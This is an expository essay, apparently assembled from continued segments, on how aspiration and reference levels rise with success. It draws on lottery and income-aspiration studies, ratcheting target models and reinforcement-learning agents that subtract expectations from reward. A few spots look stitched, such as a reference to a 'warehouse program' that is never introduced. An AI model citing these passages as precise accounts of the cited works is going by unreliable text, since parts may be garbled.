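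Big winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference remained after ten years, according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations for every 100,000 dollars won (95 percent confidence interval 0.043 to 0.091). At that rate, a prize would need to be nearly 900,000 dollars for its effect to match the margin of error in a study the size of Brickman's. Winners also said they were slightly happier, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the prizes had no clear effect on mental health or on satisfaction with friends and family.

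These results contradict the claim that people adapt completely to money when they judge their lives as a whole. They are weaker evidence about pleasure. Winners answered the survey at least five years after winning, so the weak result for happiness could mean that their joy had faded or that it was never large. Lindqvist suspects that people answer a question about happiness by how they feel at the moment, whereas satisfaction has more to do with "having what you think you can demand of life". If he is right, people judge their satisfaction by comparing their lives with a standard, and the winners' lasting satisfaction would suggest that their standard had not risen enough to match the prize.

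People adapt to some events much less than the treadmill predicts. Lykken and Tellegen once concluded that adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* contrasts this with later work by Diener, Lucas and their colleagues, who found that happiness is fairly stable but can change a great deal and stay changed. The usual examples are unemployment and marriage. Marriage seems the less convincing example. According to Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?*, an unmarried person would have to win several million to become as happy as a married one, but married people may have been different to begin with. Even so, Replication Index (2026) reasonably asks how adaptation theory could explain couples who are still happy together after 50 years.

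### What people call enough

Researchers have to ask people about their standard directly to find out whether it rises. *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness* (Stutzer, 2003) used a Swiss survey from the early 1990s in which about 4,500 people stated what monthly income they would consider sufficient for their household. Respondents whose household income was 10 percent higher named a sufficient income 4.2 percent higher, other things being equal. In a second survey, people stated the bare minimum a household needed to make ends meet. Those whose income had been 10 percent higher in 1999 named a minimum 4.5 percent higher in 2000.

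The Dutch economist Bernard van Praag had been measuring the same thing since about 1970 under the name "preference drift". His questionnaire asks people which incomes they would call very low, low, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good in their own circumstances. He averages the logarithms of the six answers and estimates how that average varies with the person's current income. *The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction* (Van Praag, 2004) reports a slope of about 0.5 to 0.6, so a 10 percent higher income goes with standards 5 to 6 percent higher. A slope of zero would mean that people's standards did not depend on what they earned, while a slope of one would mean that standards rose in full proportion to income, so that a raise left people no more satisfied in the long run. Van Praag says that Brickman and Campbell leaned towards a slope of one, but that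 he could not find it in the data.

In his example of a pay rise, the employee at first judges the new salary by her old standards, and it looks very good. Then her standards rise, and with a slope of 0.6, she loses 60 percent of the initial gain in satisfaction.

Stutzer's results are similar. His data also include people's ratings of their life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. Doubling a household's income was associated with a 0.185-point rise in satisfaction. His estimates imply that the rise would have been about 0.30 points if the household's idea of a sufficient income had stayed the same, so the rising standard offsets a little over a third of the benefit.

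### Why a slope below one matters

Suppose a woman earns 3,000 francs a month, thinks 3,600 would be enough, and then gets a job that pays 3,600. With Stutzer's slope of 0.42, the 20 percent raise increases her standard by about 8 percent, to roughly 3,890 francs. If she reaches that, her standard rises by another 3 percent, to about 4,010. Each success raises her standard by less than the one before, and the standard never passes about 4,110 francs.

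With a slope of one, she would want 4,320 francs after reaching 3,600, and 5,184 after reaching 4,320. She would always want 20 percent more than she had. With a slope of 1.1, the percentage would also grow, from 20 to 22 to 25.

In general, let $g$ be the logarithm of the ratio between what she wants at the start and what she has, and let $b$ be the slope. If she reaches every target, the logarithm of her standard ends up above that of her original income by

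$$g + bg + b^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-b}$$

provided that $b$ is below one. When $b$ is one or more, the sum has no limit. The total climb also depends heavily on how close the slope is to one. At 0.6, the top of van Praag's range, the woman's standard would settle at about 4,730 francs, and at 0.9 it would pass 18,000.

This calculation makes the large assumption that differences between people show how one person would change over time. Households answered Stutzer's main survey only once. People who understate their income may also understate what they need, which would create a link between the two answers even if standards never moved. Random mistakes in reported income would instead make the slope look too flat. His second survey used the previous year's income, but most incomes change little in a year, so the results still mainly reflect differences between richer and poorer households.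 He leaves open how fast a person's standard moves after a raise.

People's aims also depend on other people's incomes. Stutzer found that the income people called sufficient was 1.9 percent higher where the average income in their community was 10 percent higher. Expensive housing could explain some of this, but the effect was 2.3 percent for people who had contact with their neighbours and only 1.2 percent for the rest, who presumably face the same prices.

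When everyone gets richer together, the standard rises both because a person's own income rises and because other people's incomes do. Adding Stutzer's estimates of these two effects gives a combined slope of about 0.6. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Easterlin raised a related puzzle. Richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, yet average happiness in industrialised countries has not risen with economic growth. Easterlin's explanation is that aspirations rise in step with income when everybody's income rises, which would require a combined slope of one.

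A figure of 0.6 falls well short of that, but it counts only comparisons within the community. People may also compare themselves with colleagues or with families on television. Stutzer mentions that van de Stadt, Kapteyn and van de Geer analysed two waves of panel data and could not reject the idea that satisfaction with income is entirely relative, although their results also fitted a partly relative account. The evidence for a slope below one is therefore fairly good when one person's income rises, but much weaker when a whole society's income rises.

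### Standards that rise faster than they fall

Aspirations may also rise faster and further than they fall. Stutzer concludes this from comparing people whose finances had recently improved with people whose finances had worsened. Those whose finances had worsened had adjusted their aspirations less to their new situation.

If that is right, the settling point in the example above is too low for anyone with an unsteady income. A self-employed builder might raise the income he considers enough in each good year and lower it only partly in each bad one. Over a decade, his standard would rise even if his average income did not. Whether it would level off near what he earns in his best year or keep rising depends on details of how he adjusts it, which a survey like Stutzer's can't reveal.

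Losses also seem to affect health more than gains do. *Income, Self-Rated Health, and Morbidity* reviews a Swedish study in which falls in income affected how people rated their health more than rises did. This asymmetry is different, though, because a person can suffer more from a loss than she benefits from a gain without changing her idea of how much is enough.

Standards also change for reasons unrelated to success. In Stutzer's data, couples with two young children named a sufficient income 19.4 percent higher than single people did, so a parent who starts asking for more money may just have more people to support.

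### Do people stop when they have enough?

The average household in Stutzer's survey earned 5,653 francs a month and considered 4,422 sufficient, so by its own account it already had more than enough. Simon's satisficer would stop looking at that point, but most people with a sufficient income don't quit their jobs. The income people call sufficient therefore can't be the level at which they stop trying to earn more. Stutzer acknowledges that it may not capture their true aspiration, but his argument depends only on the two rising and falling together.

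How people behave after a windfall is a better guide to whether they keep striving. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used tax and employment records to follow about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. A prize of a million kronor, about 140,000 dollars, was nearly six times the median Swede's yearly disposable income in 2000. It reduced the working week by 1.3 hours, or 4 percent, and yearly earnings by about 5.5 percent of the average. It lowered the share of winners in work by only about two percentage points.

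This is not evidence of rising aims. Before the draw, the average winner could expect lifetime resources of about 4.7 million kronor, and the prize added only about a fifth. A winner whose wants had not changed would still have to work for most of what he wanted. Cesarini and colleagues found that a standard economic model with fixed preferences fits the winners' behaviour fairly well. In that model, people spread a windfall over the rest of their lives, using it for both spending and free time.

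The timing is more informative, because if winners' standards gradually rose to absorb the prize, they should go back to their old hours once they got used to the money. Winners' earnings stayed lower for more than ten years, and among those under 55 the fall did not tend to shrink. The fall in the share of winners working did get smaller after five years, so some may have returned to work, and people who cut their hours can't always get them back. Still, if standards had caught up completely with the prize, earnings and employment should have recovered more clearly.

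Americans reduce their work more. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, found that households earned about $2.30 less per year for each extra $100 of wealth. They also found that for each extra dollar of unearned income, households on average earned 50 cents less from work, paid 10 cents less in taxes on those earnings, and spent 60 cents more in the year they received it.

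The response was strongest among households that already had the highest incomes. They gave up $3.10 of yearly earnings per $100 of wealth, compared with $1.30 for households in the poorest quarter, which used most of the money to increase their spending. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who have got more always strive harder, although high earners also have more earnings to give up. Golosov and colleagues point out that the Swedish and Dutch estimates are noticeably smaller than theirs even when the measures are the same, which is a reason not to treat any of these figures as a constant of human nature.

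### Higher targets after success

A lottery prize comes by luck. It would be more troubling if people's targets rose because they had achieved something, and psychologists who study goals have argued about this for decades. Control theory, the approach Powers and colleagues take, explains action as the reduction of an error, the gap between a person's target and their current state. Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke objected in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) that this leaves out how people first create the gap, by taking on a challenge, and then work to close it. For example, a swimmer who has just broken 60 seconds for 100 metres may set herself a target of 58.

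Much of the quarrel has been about whether confidence in one's own ability can make people perform worse. In 2012, Bandura published a list of 20 supposed deficiencies in the control theorists' experiments on this. A reply on a website at Ohio University dismisses 15 of them as false or mostly false and the other five as true but trivial. Settling this dispute would not establish whether success raises targets.

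Phillips, Hollenbeck and Ilgen tested the disagreement about targets more directly in *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation* (1996). They gave people four kinds of intellectual task over several trials and let them choose how many problems to do. Setting a goal above one's past performance was "not uncommon", even among people who had a lot of experience with the tasks. This counts against a simple version of control theory in which people only close the gap between their goals and their performance.

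A goal can stay above past performance without rising. Someone who aims to solve ten problems every round and always solves eight never changes her goal. If she has a bad round and solves only six, the gap widens even though her goal is the same. Phillips and colleagues rightly separated gaps driven by goals from gaps driven by performance. To show a ratchet, they would also need to find that people who reached a goal raised the next one by more than people who missed it lowered theirs.

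Control theorists have an explanation even for goals that clearly rise. In the hierarchy that Powers and colleagues describe, a higher system sets the reference levels of lower ones. The swimmer may lower her target time from 60 seconds to 58 because she wants to qualify for a championship and the qualifying time is 55. Each new target then reduces an error at a higher level, where the aim hasn't moved. Bandura and Locke would say that the same swimmer keeps creating new challenges for herself. Her targets would look the same on either account until she swam 55 seconds. She could then stop if all she wanted was to qualify, but would soon be aiming for 54 if each success produces a new challenge.

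## When does a moving reference level settle, and when does it grow without limit?

The self-employed builder revises his idea of enough after every good or bad year. Whether it levels off depends on the rule he uses, and one formula with a few adjustable parts covers most of the possibilities:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + a\,(x_t - r_t) + m$$

Here $r_t$ is the reference level at step $t$, and $x_t$ is the state the agent achieves. The adaptation rate $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between $r_t$ and $x_t$ that the level closes in one step. The rule also adds the margin $m$ at every step, whatever the gap.

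Without the margin, this resembles a model of aspirations that Lewin and colleagues proposed in 1944. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* tested that model on field data. A unit's previous aspiration level and the gap between that level and the unit's performance both helped predict its current aspiration level.

Suppose the level starts at 100, with $a = 0.1$ and no margin. If the agent achieves 150 every time, the level rises to 133 after ten steps and almost to 150 after fifty, but never passes 150. If the agent achieves exactly what it aims for, the level stays at 100 because there is no gap to close. Adaptation alone can't raise the level above its starting point or the agent's best result, whichever is higher.

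### A margin after every success

If the agent reaches its target every time and the margin is 1, the gap is always zero and the level rises by 1 at each step. A level of 100 reaches 200 after a hundred steps and 1,100 after a thousand. The warehouse program follows this rule with a margin of 3. If the margin is instead a fixed proportion $g$ of the level, the level grows exponentially. At 1 percent a step, a level of 100 reaches about 270 after a hundred steps and about 2.1 million after a thousand.

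Companies set targets with rules like this. Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013), in *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*, studied yearly revenue targets at 376 branches of a travel retailer. In their basic equation, the percentage change in a branch's target equals a constant plus a share of the percentage by which the branch beat or missed its last target. The constant often reflects company-wide growth. If it were 3 percent, the target for a branch that met every target exactly would double in about 24 years.

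### A pull toward an anchor

If the agent still reaches every target, but a pull of strength $\lambda$ draws the level toward an anchor $b$, the rule becomes

$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \lambda\,(b - r_t) + m$$

The level stops rising at $b + m/\lambda$, where the pull takes away as much as the margin adds. With an anchor $b$ of 100, a margin $m$ of 1 and a pull $\lambda$ of 0.05, it settles at 120. Halving the pull moves the settling point to 140.

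A proportional margin is harder to contain. Suppose the rule first pulls the level toward the anchor and then raises the result by a proportion $g$. Each unit of the old level contributes $(1-\lambda)(1+g)$ units to the new one, so the level settles only if that product is below 1. With a pull of $\lambda = 0.05$ and an anchor of 100, the level settles at about 125 when $g$ is 1 percent, at about 433 when $g$ is 4 percent and at 2,100 when $g$ is 5 percent. At 6 percent, it grows without limit. An anchor that holds the level down in a trial with a small margin could therefore fail to limit it when the margin is slightly larger.

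The calculation with Stutzer's incomes applies the additive rule to the logarithm of income. A slope of 0.42 is equivalent to a pull of 0.58 toward the woman's original income, while a slope of one would mean no pull. The margin is the 20 percent more that she wants. The formula gives the same limit of about 4,110 francs.

An anchor limits the reference level only if the anchor itself stays fixed. Aranda and colleagues found that a branch's target rose more if its previous target had been below what comparable branches achieved. This draws the branches' targets together, but if all the branches improve, the standard rises with them. Similarly, if a household judges its income by its neighbours' incomes, its standard rises when theirs do.

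### When the world sets the limit

Even without an anchor, an agent may run out of room. Suppose it can achieve at most $c = 200$, with $a = 0.1$ and a margin of 1. Its level climbs from 100 to 200 in a hundred steps. After that, each shortfall lowers the level by a tenth of the gap while the margin keeps adding 1, so the level settles at

$$c + \frac{m}{a} = 210$$

The agent is now always ten units short and presses permanently against its capacity. If it finds a way to raise that capacity to 400, the level will climb to 410. The limit lies in the world and not in the goal, so the goal is still unbounded over time. (If the margin came only after a success, as in the warehouse, the level would never be more than one margin above capacity.)

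With a proportional margin, the level can rise above what the agent can achieve. If $g$ is smaller than $a$, the level settles at $ac/(a-g)$, which is 222 for a margin of 1 percent. If $g$ is at least as large as $a$, the level grows without limit, although the agent never gets beyond 200.

*Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) shows that a margin can be useful in a world with fixed limits. Its agent chooses repeatedly from the same few options without knowing how well each pays on average. It tries a new option only when every option it has tried falls below its aspiration level. At most steps, the aspiration level moves toward the best average payoff so far, but at increasingly rare steps it jumps to a fixed amount above that average.

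Suppose an agent has three options, which always pay 60, 80 and 100. It starts with the option that pays 60 and an aspiration level of 50. Without the jumps, it would choose that option forever. A jump to 70 makes 60 unsatisfactory, so the agent tries something else, and later jumps lead it to the option that pays 100. If each jump goes ten units above the best average, the aspiration level never passes 110 and stays close to 100 nearly all the time. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that, even when payoffs are random, the agent ends up choosing the best option almost all the time. In this example, the aspiration level stays near 100 because the options never change. If someone added an option that paid 500, the level would soon rise towards 500.

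The cost of changing can also bring an agent to rest. In a model by Attouch and Soubeyran (2009), in *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes*, an agent moves only if the improvement in its payoff, multiplied by the time $T$ it will enjoy it, is at least $\theta$ times the distance it must move. Adding up all the moves shows that the total distance can't exceed

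$$\frac{T\,(u_{\max} - u_0)}{\theta}$$

where $u_0$ is the starting payoff and $u_{\max}$ the highest possible one. With $T = 1$ and $\theta = 2$, an agent that starts at 40 and can't get more than 100 will travel at most 30 units. It may stop short of the best place and still feel frustrated. But this depends on the highest payoff being finite, as it is for an agent with limited needs. If every extra unit of distance brought three more units of payoff, the agent would always find it worthwhile to go on.

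### Targets that erode

So far the agent has reached its target whenever it could, but the simple feedback loop of Powers and colleagues always falls slightly short. With a loop gain $G$ of 9, it reaches only 90 percent of its target. If $a = 0.1$ and there is no margin, that shortfall lowers the target by 1 percent at each step. The target falls from 100 to 37 after a hundred steps and continues toward zero. A margin of 1 would hold it at 100. With the same margin and a gain of 99, it would rise to 1,000. In general, the target settles at $m(1+G)/a$, so a more accurate controller ends up with a higher target.

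In system dynamics, a method of simulating organisations as sets of feedback loops, a target that moves with performance is called a floating goal. In *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, Barlas and Yasarcan simulate a workforce whose performance starts at 100 and could ideally reach 1,000. Management announces a goal, but the staff work toward their own implicit goal. When the implicit goal depends only on their past performance, it sinks to about the level they have already reached, and improvement stops far below the announced goal.

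If the staff give the announced goal half the weight and past performance the other half, they eventually reach the goal in full, because their past performance keeps rising too. The announced goal is fixed and has no margin added to it, so any positive weight on it will bring the reference level there in time.

Deadlines change this. Barlas and Yasarcan add a loss of motivation when the remaining work looks impossible in the time left. Discouraged staff improve more slowly and pay less attention to the announced goal. With 200 days available, staff reach a goal of 400. If the goal is 450, they recover between about day 50 and day 175 and then give up, and if it is 600, they never start to improve.

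As a remedy, Barlas and Yasarcan set the announced goal based on recent progress. The goal must exceed current performance by at least half a unit for each day in the manager's planning period, so a 90-day period requires a margin of at least 45. It may never exceed 1,000. In their simulations, performance then reaches about 500 in 200 days, 750 in 350 days and 1,000 in 500 days. Staff in this model can always improve faster than their performance decays, so without the ceiling the goal and performance could keep rising together. The Systems Thinker, a management publication, calls this upward version "soaring" goals and finds it in quality-improvement and self-development programmes.

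These simulations use chosen numbers, so they show what could happen in a company but not how often it happens. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* proposes that whole service industries get stuck with falling standards, and begins from a five-point drop in an American index of customer satisfaction with services between 1994 and 2000. The drop is ambiguous evidence, though, because satisfaction would also fall if the service stayed the same and customers' standards rose.

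### Unequal rates

A ratchet can raise a level with no margin at all. Suppose the agent's results scatter around its target in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Half the results are too high and half too low. Averaged over all steps, the excess above the target is about $0.4\sigma$, and so is the shortfall below it. If the level closes a share $a_{\text{up}}$ of each excess and $a_{\text{down}}$ of each shortfall, it rises on average by

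$$0.4\,\sigma\,(a_{\text{up}} - a_{\text{down}})$$

per step. With a standard deviation of 10 and rates of 0.3 and 0.1, successes add 1.2 units and failures take away 0.4, so the level gains 0.8 units a step. Luck alone raises the level, and a less consistent agent ratchets faster than a steady one. An anchor at 100 with a pull of 0.05 would stop the climb at about 116.

When the reference level adjusts up and down at equal rates, the upward trend disappears, but there is still no fixed limit. At a rate of 0.2 in both directions, the level wanders at random and is as likely to end below its start as above it. It typically ends about 20 units away after a hundred steps and 200 after ten thousand.

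All of this assumes that results follow the target, so an agent aiming for 200 gets about 200. If the builder earns 100 a year on average regardless of his target, with the same scatter and unequal rates, his standard will stay around 104 or 105. The higher it goes, the more often he falls short, and frequent small reductions cancel the occasional large increase. If he never lowered his standard, it would rise gradually toward his best year's earnings. His standard would keep rising only if higher standards led him to earn more.

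Most cases lie in between. Suppose a fraction $k$ of any rise in the target shows up in the results, which would otherwise average $\mu$. With equal rates and a margin $m$, the level settles at

$$\mu + \frac{m}{a(1-k)}$$

For $\mu = 100$, $a = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, the target settles at 110 if it has no effect on results, at 120 if half of its rise shows up in results, and at 200 if nine tenths does. If all of its rise shows up, the target grows without limit.

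A drifting reference level climbs without limit, and the goal becomes open-ended, when three other conditions also hold: the rule that updates the level includes a margin or raises it faster than it lowers it, nothing pulls the level back toward a fixed value, and higher targets keep bringing higher results.

Company targets often move asymmetrically. According to *Target Ratcheting*, a note on managers' incentives, earlier studies found that firms raised targets after managers beat them, but lowered them less, or not at all, after managers missed them. Aranda and colleagues found that this asymmetry was significant only where a branch's target had been well above or well below the performance of comparable branches. Higher targets also may not lead to better results. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) pointed out that an enterprise must weigh the reward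 for good results now against the harder targets they bring later. Managers who hold back for this reason weaken the feedback that keeps targets rising.

### A proof that preferences stay bounded

A published proof covers the case without a margin. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, describe how people's tastes might change as a recommendation system, such as the one that picks videos on a website, shows them things. They represent a user's tastes as a list of numbers $\pi_t$, and each item as a list of the same length. In their model of hedonic adaptation, tastes drift toward a fixed baseline $\bar\pi$:

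$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(\bar\pi - \pi_t)$$

In two other models, tastes move toward whatever the system shows, or toward pleasant surprises and away from disappointments.

The proof that tastes never become arbitrarily strong works one step at a time. Each update puts the new taste somewhere between the old one and another point, which is always the baseline, an item or the exact opposite of an item. If every such point and the starting taste lie between −1 and 1, an average of two of them does too, so the next taste can't leave that range, nor can any later one. (The published version leaves the baseline out of its list of points, which matters only if the baseline lies outside the range that the others span.)

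Adding a margin of 0.01 with $\gamma = 0.1$ would raise the ceiling from 1 to 1.1. The arithmetic is the same as for an agent at full capacity. The bound exists because the catalogue of items is fixed. If the system could always produce something slightly more extreme than the user's current taste, the range would grow with the taste and the proof would no longer apply.

Curmei and colleagues find unlimited interest in one kind of content implausible, so they criticise a 2019 model in which repeated recommendations make a user's preferences grow without limit. That's a fair objection to a model of taste, but they did not test their own formulas on data from real users, and their hedonic-adaptation model assumes a fixed baseline. Their result also concerns what people like, so it doesn't show that the amount people would call enough is bounded.

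Curmei and colleagues' model of surprise includes something close to a reference level, a running average of the user's past ratings. In simulations, this average cycles rather than settling or growing without limit. When the system always recommends the item it expects the user to rate highest, her ratings rise and her expectations catch up. After a slight disappointment, she turns against the item and her interest falls almost to nothing. Once her expectations have fallen far enough, something else pleases her and the cycle starts again. Curmei and colleagues found no sign of such cycles in the psychological research they reviewed, and treat this as a possible weakness of the model.

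### Aspirations and growth

Genicot and Ray (2017), in *Aspirations and inequality*, let a society's aspirations move with its incomes. In their model, each parent divides an income between spending and investing for one child. The parent values the child's wealth at any level and gets extra satisfaction from any part that exceeds the parent's aspiration. That aspiration might, for example, be halfway between the parent's own income and the average income. Aspirations always lie within the range of existing incomes, so the richest parents never aspire to more than their own income.

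An aspiration somewhat above a parent's income makes the parent invest more. If the aspiration is too high, the parent gives up, investment drops suddenly, and raising the aspiration further makes no difference. Barlas and Yasarcan build the same loss of effort into their modeled workforce. A reference level set far above current achievement can therefore stop rising because people give up on reaching it.

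The long-run outcome depends on the returns to investment. If returns diminish enough to keep incomes bounded, a society in which every family keeps the same income from one generation to the next can have only two income levels. Parents at the higher level are satisfied, and parents at the lower level are frustrated. If each unit of investment always brings the same return, wealth can grow forever. A society that starts fairly equal then converges on equal incomes that grow at the same rate. In a more unequal society, the poorer families never catch up, and the gap widens without limit.

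Aspirations can account for nearly all of this growth. In one of Genicot and Ray's examples, each unit invested returns 2.1 units per generation. Solving their equations with the example's figures shows that a parent whose aspiration equals his own income leaves his child about 66 percent richer than himself, while a parent who has given up on his aspiration leaves his child only 0.1 percent richer.

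This endless growth occurs even though the aspiration rule has no margin and treats gains and losses alike. The parents value wealth above the aspiration, so those who can reach it overshoot it, and the next generation's aspiration starts from the higher income. In the updating rule, an agent that always ends up $s$ units above its level raises it by $as$ at each step, as if the rule had a margin of that size.

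Even a true satisficer can overshoot in this way. Suppose a dealer selling a series of houses receives offers spread evenly between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars for each, and takes the first one above 15,000. The offers she accepts will average 17,500. If she moves her standard a tenth of the way toward the sale price each time, it will rise to about 15,250 after the first sale and keep rising toward 20,000, although she never tries to get the best price. When it reaches 19,000, she will need an average of ten offers to make a sale instead of two. Her standard is limited only by the highest price buyers will offer, unless she lowers it because of the longer waits.

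## Is an agent with a rising reference level a maximizer under another name?

The dealer whose standard gradually rises towards 20,000 dollars ends up holding out for almost the highest price any buyer will pay. Someone who met her late in her career could easily think she had wanted the best price all along. Whether an agent like her is a maximizer depends on how much the part of an outcome above the reference level adds to its score. If this surplus counts in full, the agent is a maximizer from the start, however its level moves. An agent whose score excludes the surplus can be satisfied at any given moment, and it makes a maximizer's choices in the long run only under particular conditions.

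### Subtracting a standard from every reward

Suppose a delivery program earns 5 points on an ordinary day and 8 on a day when it plans its route well. Its designer decides to score it against a standard of 6, so an ordinary day now scores −1 and a good one 2. The program seems to have acquired an aspiration level, but its best policy is the same as before. In a continuing problem, meaning one that never ends, subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward lowers the value of every policy by

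$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a standard of 6, that is 600 points. The value of good planning falls from 800 to 200, and the value of ordinary driving falls from 500 to −100. The difference between them remains 300, as it would with a standard of 60.

The argument fails if the agent can end the episode. Suppose the program can only manage ordinary days, but may also resign and score zero from then on. Without the standard, working is worth 500 and resigning is worth 0. With the standard, working is worth −100, so resigning is better, because the standard is subtracted from the score only on days the program works.

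*Reward Centering* (2024) uses the harmless version to train maximizers. The learner keeps a running estimate of its average reward and subtracts it from each new reward, so the standard rises as the learner improves. This helps when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because most of each state's value is then a large constant shared by all states, and without centering the learner has to estimate that constant before it can detect the small differences between states. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centering completely removes the harm to learning caused by a large common offset in the rewards.

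A centered learner's score stays near zero however well it does, which looks like the hedonic treadmill. But the learner still prefers more reward to less at every moment, as long as it treats its reference level as given and doesn't try to keep it low. So a reference level that rises with success is not evidence that an agent has a bounded goal.

### Looking for outcomes that beat expectations

A running average is the same in every situation. An agent could instead compare each outcome with what it expected from where it stood. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses this comparison to explain how an agent might choose its own goals. His agent picks a state of the world as its goal and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in that state and 0 otherwise. For each state $s$ it keeps an estimate $\hat V(s)$ of the total discounted reward to come. The prediction error at step $t$ is

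$$\delta_t = R(s_t) + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

where $R(s_t)$ is the reward for the present state. The error is positive when things are going better than the agent expected.

If the agent adds up its discounted errors, every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. On average, what remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t = V(s_0) - \hat V(s_0)$$

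where $V(s_0)$ is the true value of the starting state under the agent's policy. Suppose the goal is two steps away, the episode ends there and $\gamma = 0.9$. The true value of the start is $0.9^2$, or 0.81. If the agent's estimates are 0.2 at the start, 0.5 halfway and 1 at the goal, its errors are 0.25, 0.4 and 0. Their discounted sum is $0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.61$, which is 0.81 minus 0.2. A detour that took three steps would have a true value of 0.729 and would yield only 0.529 of surprise. Since the agent can't change the 0.2 it started with, it gets the most surprise by getting the most value.

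The estimates must stay bounded, so that discounting shrinks the last one toward zero. They must also stay fixed, or change slowly, while the agent acts. Otherwise, the agent would add an estimate at one step and subtract a different one at the next, and the terms would no longer cancel.

Over a longer period the estimates do change, and the agent's behaviour changes with them. Once it has learned the way to its goal, its estimate for the start is 0.81 too, and the goal offers no more surprise. Gershman calls this quenching. An ordinary value maximizer at the exit of a maze would stay there collecting reward if the game let it, or walk the same winning path again and again. Gershman's agent loses interest and chooses another goal by the same measure. Suppose it has three candidates:

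| Goal | Value it could achieve | Value it expects | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Reachable but not yet learned | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks a goal it has not yet learned, masters it, and then needs another. It can finish each goal, but the rule for choosing goals has no stopping point, and Gershman concludes that the agent would keep learning without end. That requires an endless supply of new, achievable goals. With a fixed list of twenty, the agent would eventually master them all and have no reason to prefer one to another.

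This agent's estimates act as reference levels that rise after success, but it need not pursue bigger goals. Gershman describes an experiment in which Chu and Schulz asked young children to fetch a pencil from a wall. Most took one within easy reach. When the experimenters instead suggested playing a game to get the pencil, the children tended to jump for a high one. They made the task harder without getting any more pencils. An agent that has used up its easy goals may need more time and resources for the remaining ones, but this depends on its surroundings and doesn't follow from the equation.

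Gershman also considers an agent that cares about both value and surprise. With weight $\alpha$ on value, its objective is $V - (1-\alpha)\hat V$, which becomes $\alpha V$ once its estimates are exact and nothing surprises it. For any $\alpha$ above zero, the agent then maximizes ordinary value, scaled by $\alpha$.

The evidence that people work this way is weaker than the mathematics. Gershman cites Brickman's lottery study, which can't show that the winners' pleasure faded. He also cites a gambling experiment by Rutledge and colleagues, in which people's recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they said they felt at the moment. This is better evidence, but it concerns feelings. Gershman leaves the question of whether people choose their goals by expected surprise to future experiments, and he has not yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm.

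### Subtracting what the agent has learned to expect

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave learning agents a simpler kind of expectation to live up to. Each agent learns an action value $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted score it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses well afterwards. Its score for a step combines the task reward $r$ with two comparisons, one with a fixed aspiration level $\rho$ and one with its own $Q(s,a)$:

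$$f = (w_1 + w + w_3)\,r - w_3\,\rho - w\,Q(s,a)$$

Here $w_1$ is the weight on the plain reward, $w_3$ the weight on the aspiration level and $w$ the weight on the agent's expectation. The expectation rises with success, and it rises most for the best actions, so subtracting it might change the agent's preferences, whereas subtracting a constant would not.

What the agent ends up doing follows from the learning rule. The agent adjusts $Q(s,a)$ until it equals, on average, the score for the step plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

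$$Q(s,a) = (w_1 + w + w_3)\,r - w_3\,\rho - w\,Q(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Moving $w\,Q(s,a)$ to the left and dividing by $1+w$ gives

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{(w_1 + w + w_3)\,r - w_3\,\rho}{1+w} + \frac{\gamma}{1+w}\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the problem involves chance, $r$ and the last term stand for averages. An ordinary maximizer with discount factor $\gamma/(1+w)$ satisfies this equation. Its reward is the original reward times a positive constant, minus another constant, and in a continuing problem neither constant changes the best policy. So after learning, the agent is a maximizer with a shorter horizon.

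In one of Dubey and colleagues' small worlds, an agent can stay in a state with food and earn a reward of 1 at every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.95$. An agent that uses only the task reward comes to value this state at $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. One that uses only the comparison with $\rho$ scores 0.05 a step and values the state at 5. For an agent that uses both comparisons, with $w_1 = 0$ and the other two weights equal to 1, the equation becomes $Q = 0.525 + 0.495\,Q$, so $Q = 1.05/1.01$, or about 1.04, which matches the value they report.

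The fall from 100 to 1.04 reflects impatience rather than satiation. This agent stays with the food just as the others do, and it would move to an adjacent state with a reward of 2 if there were one. With $w = 1$, its effective discount factor is 0.495, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.09 percent of its size instead of 90 percent. Even a weight of 0.1 lowers the factor from 0.99 to 0.9. An agent with that weight would take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 in ten steps, while an agent without the expectation term would wait for the 2.

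The agent is impatient because it compares the reward from a single step with an expectation that covers its whole future. If Dubey and colleagues had subtracted $Q$ but added back $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, as in Gershman's prediction error, $w$ would have multiplied both value terms. Dividing by $1+w$ would then have restored the original discount factor.

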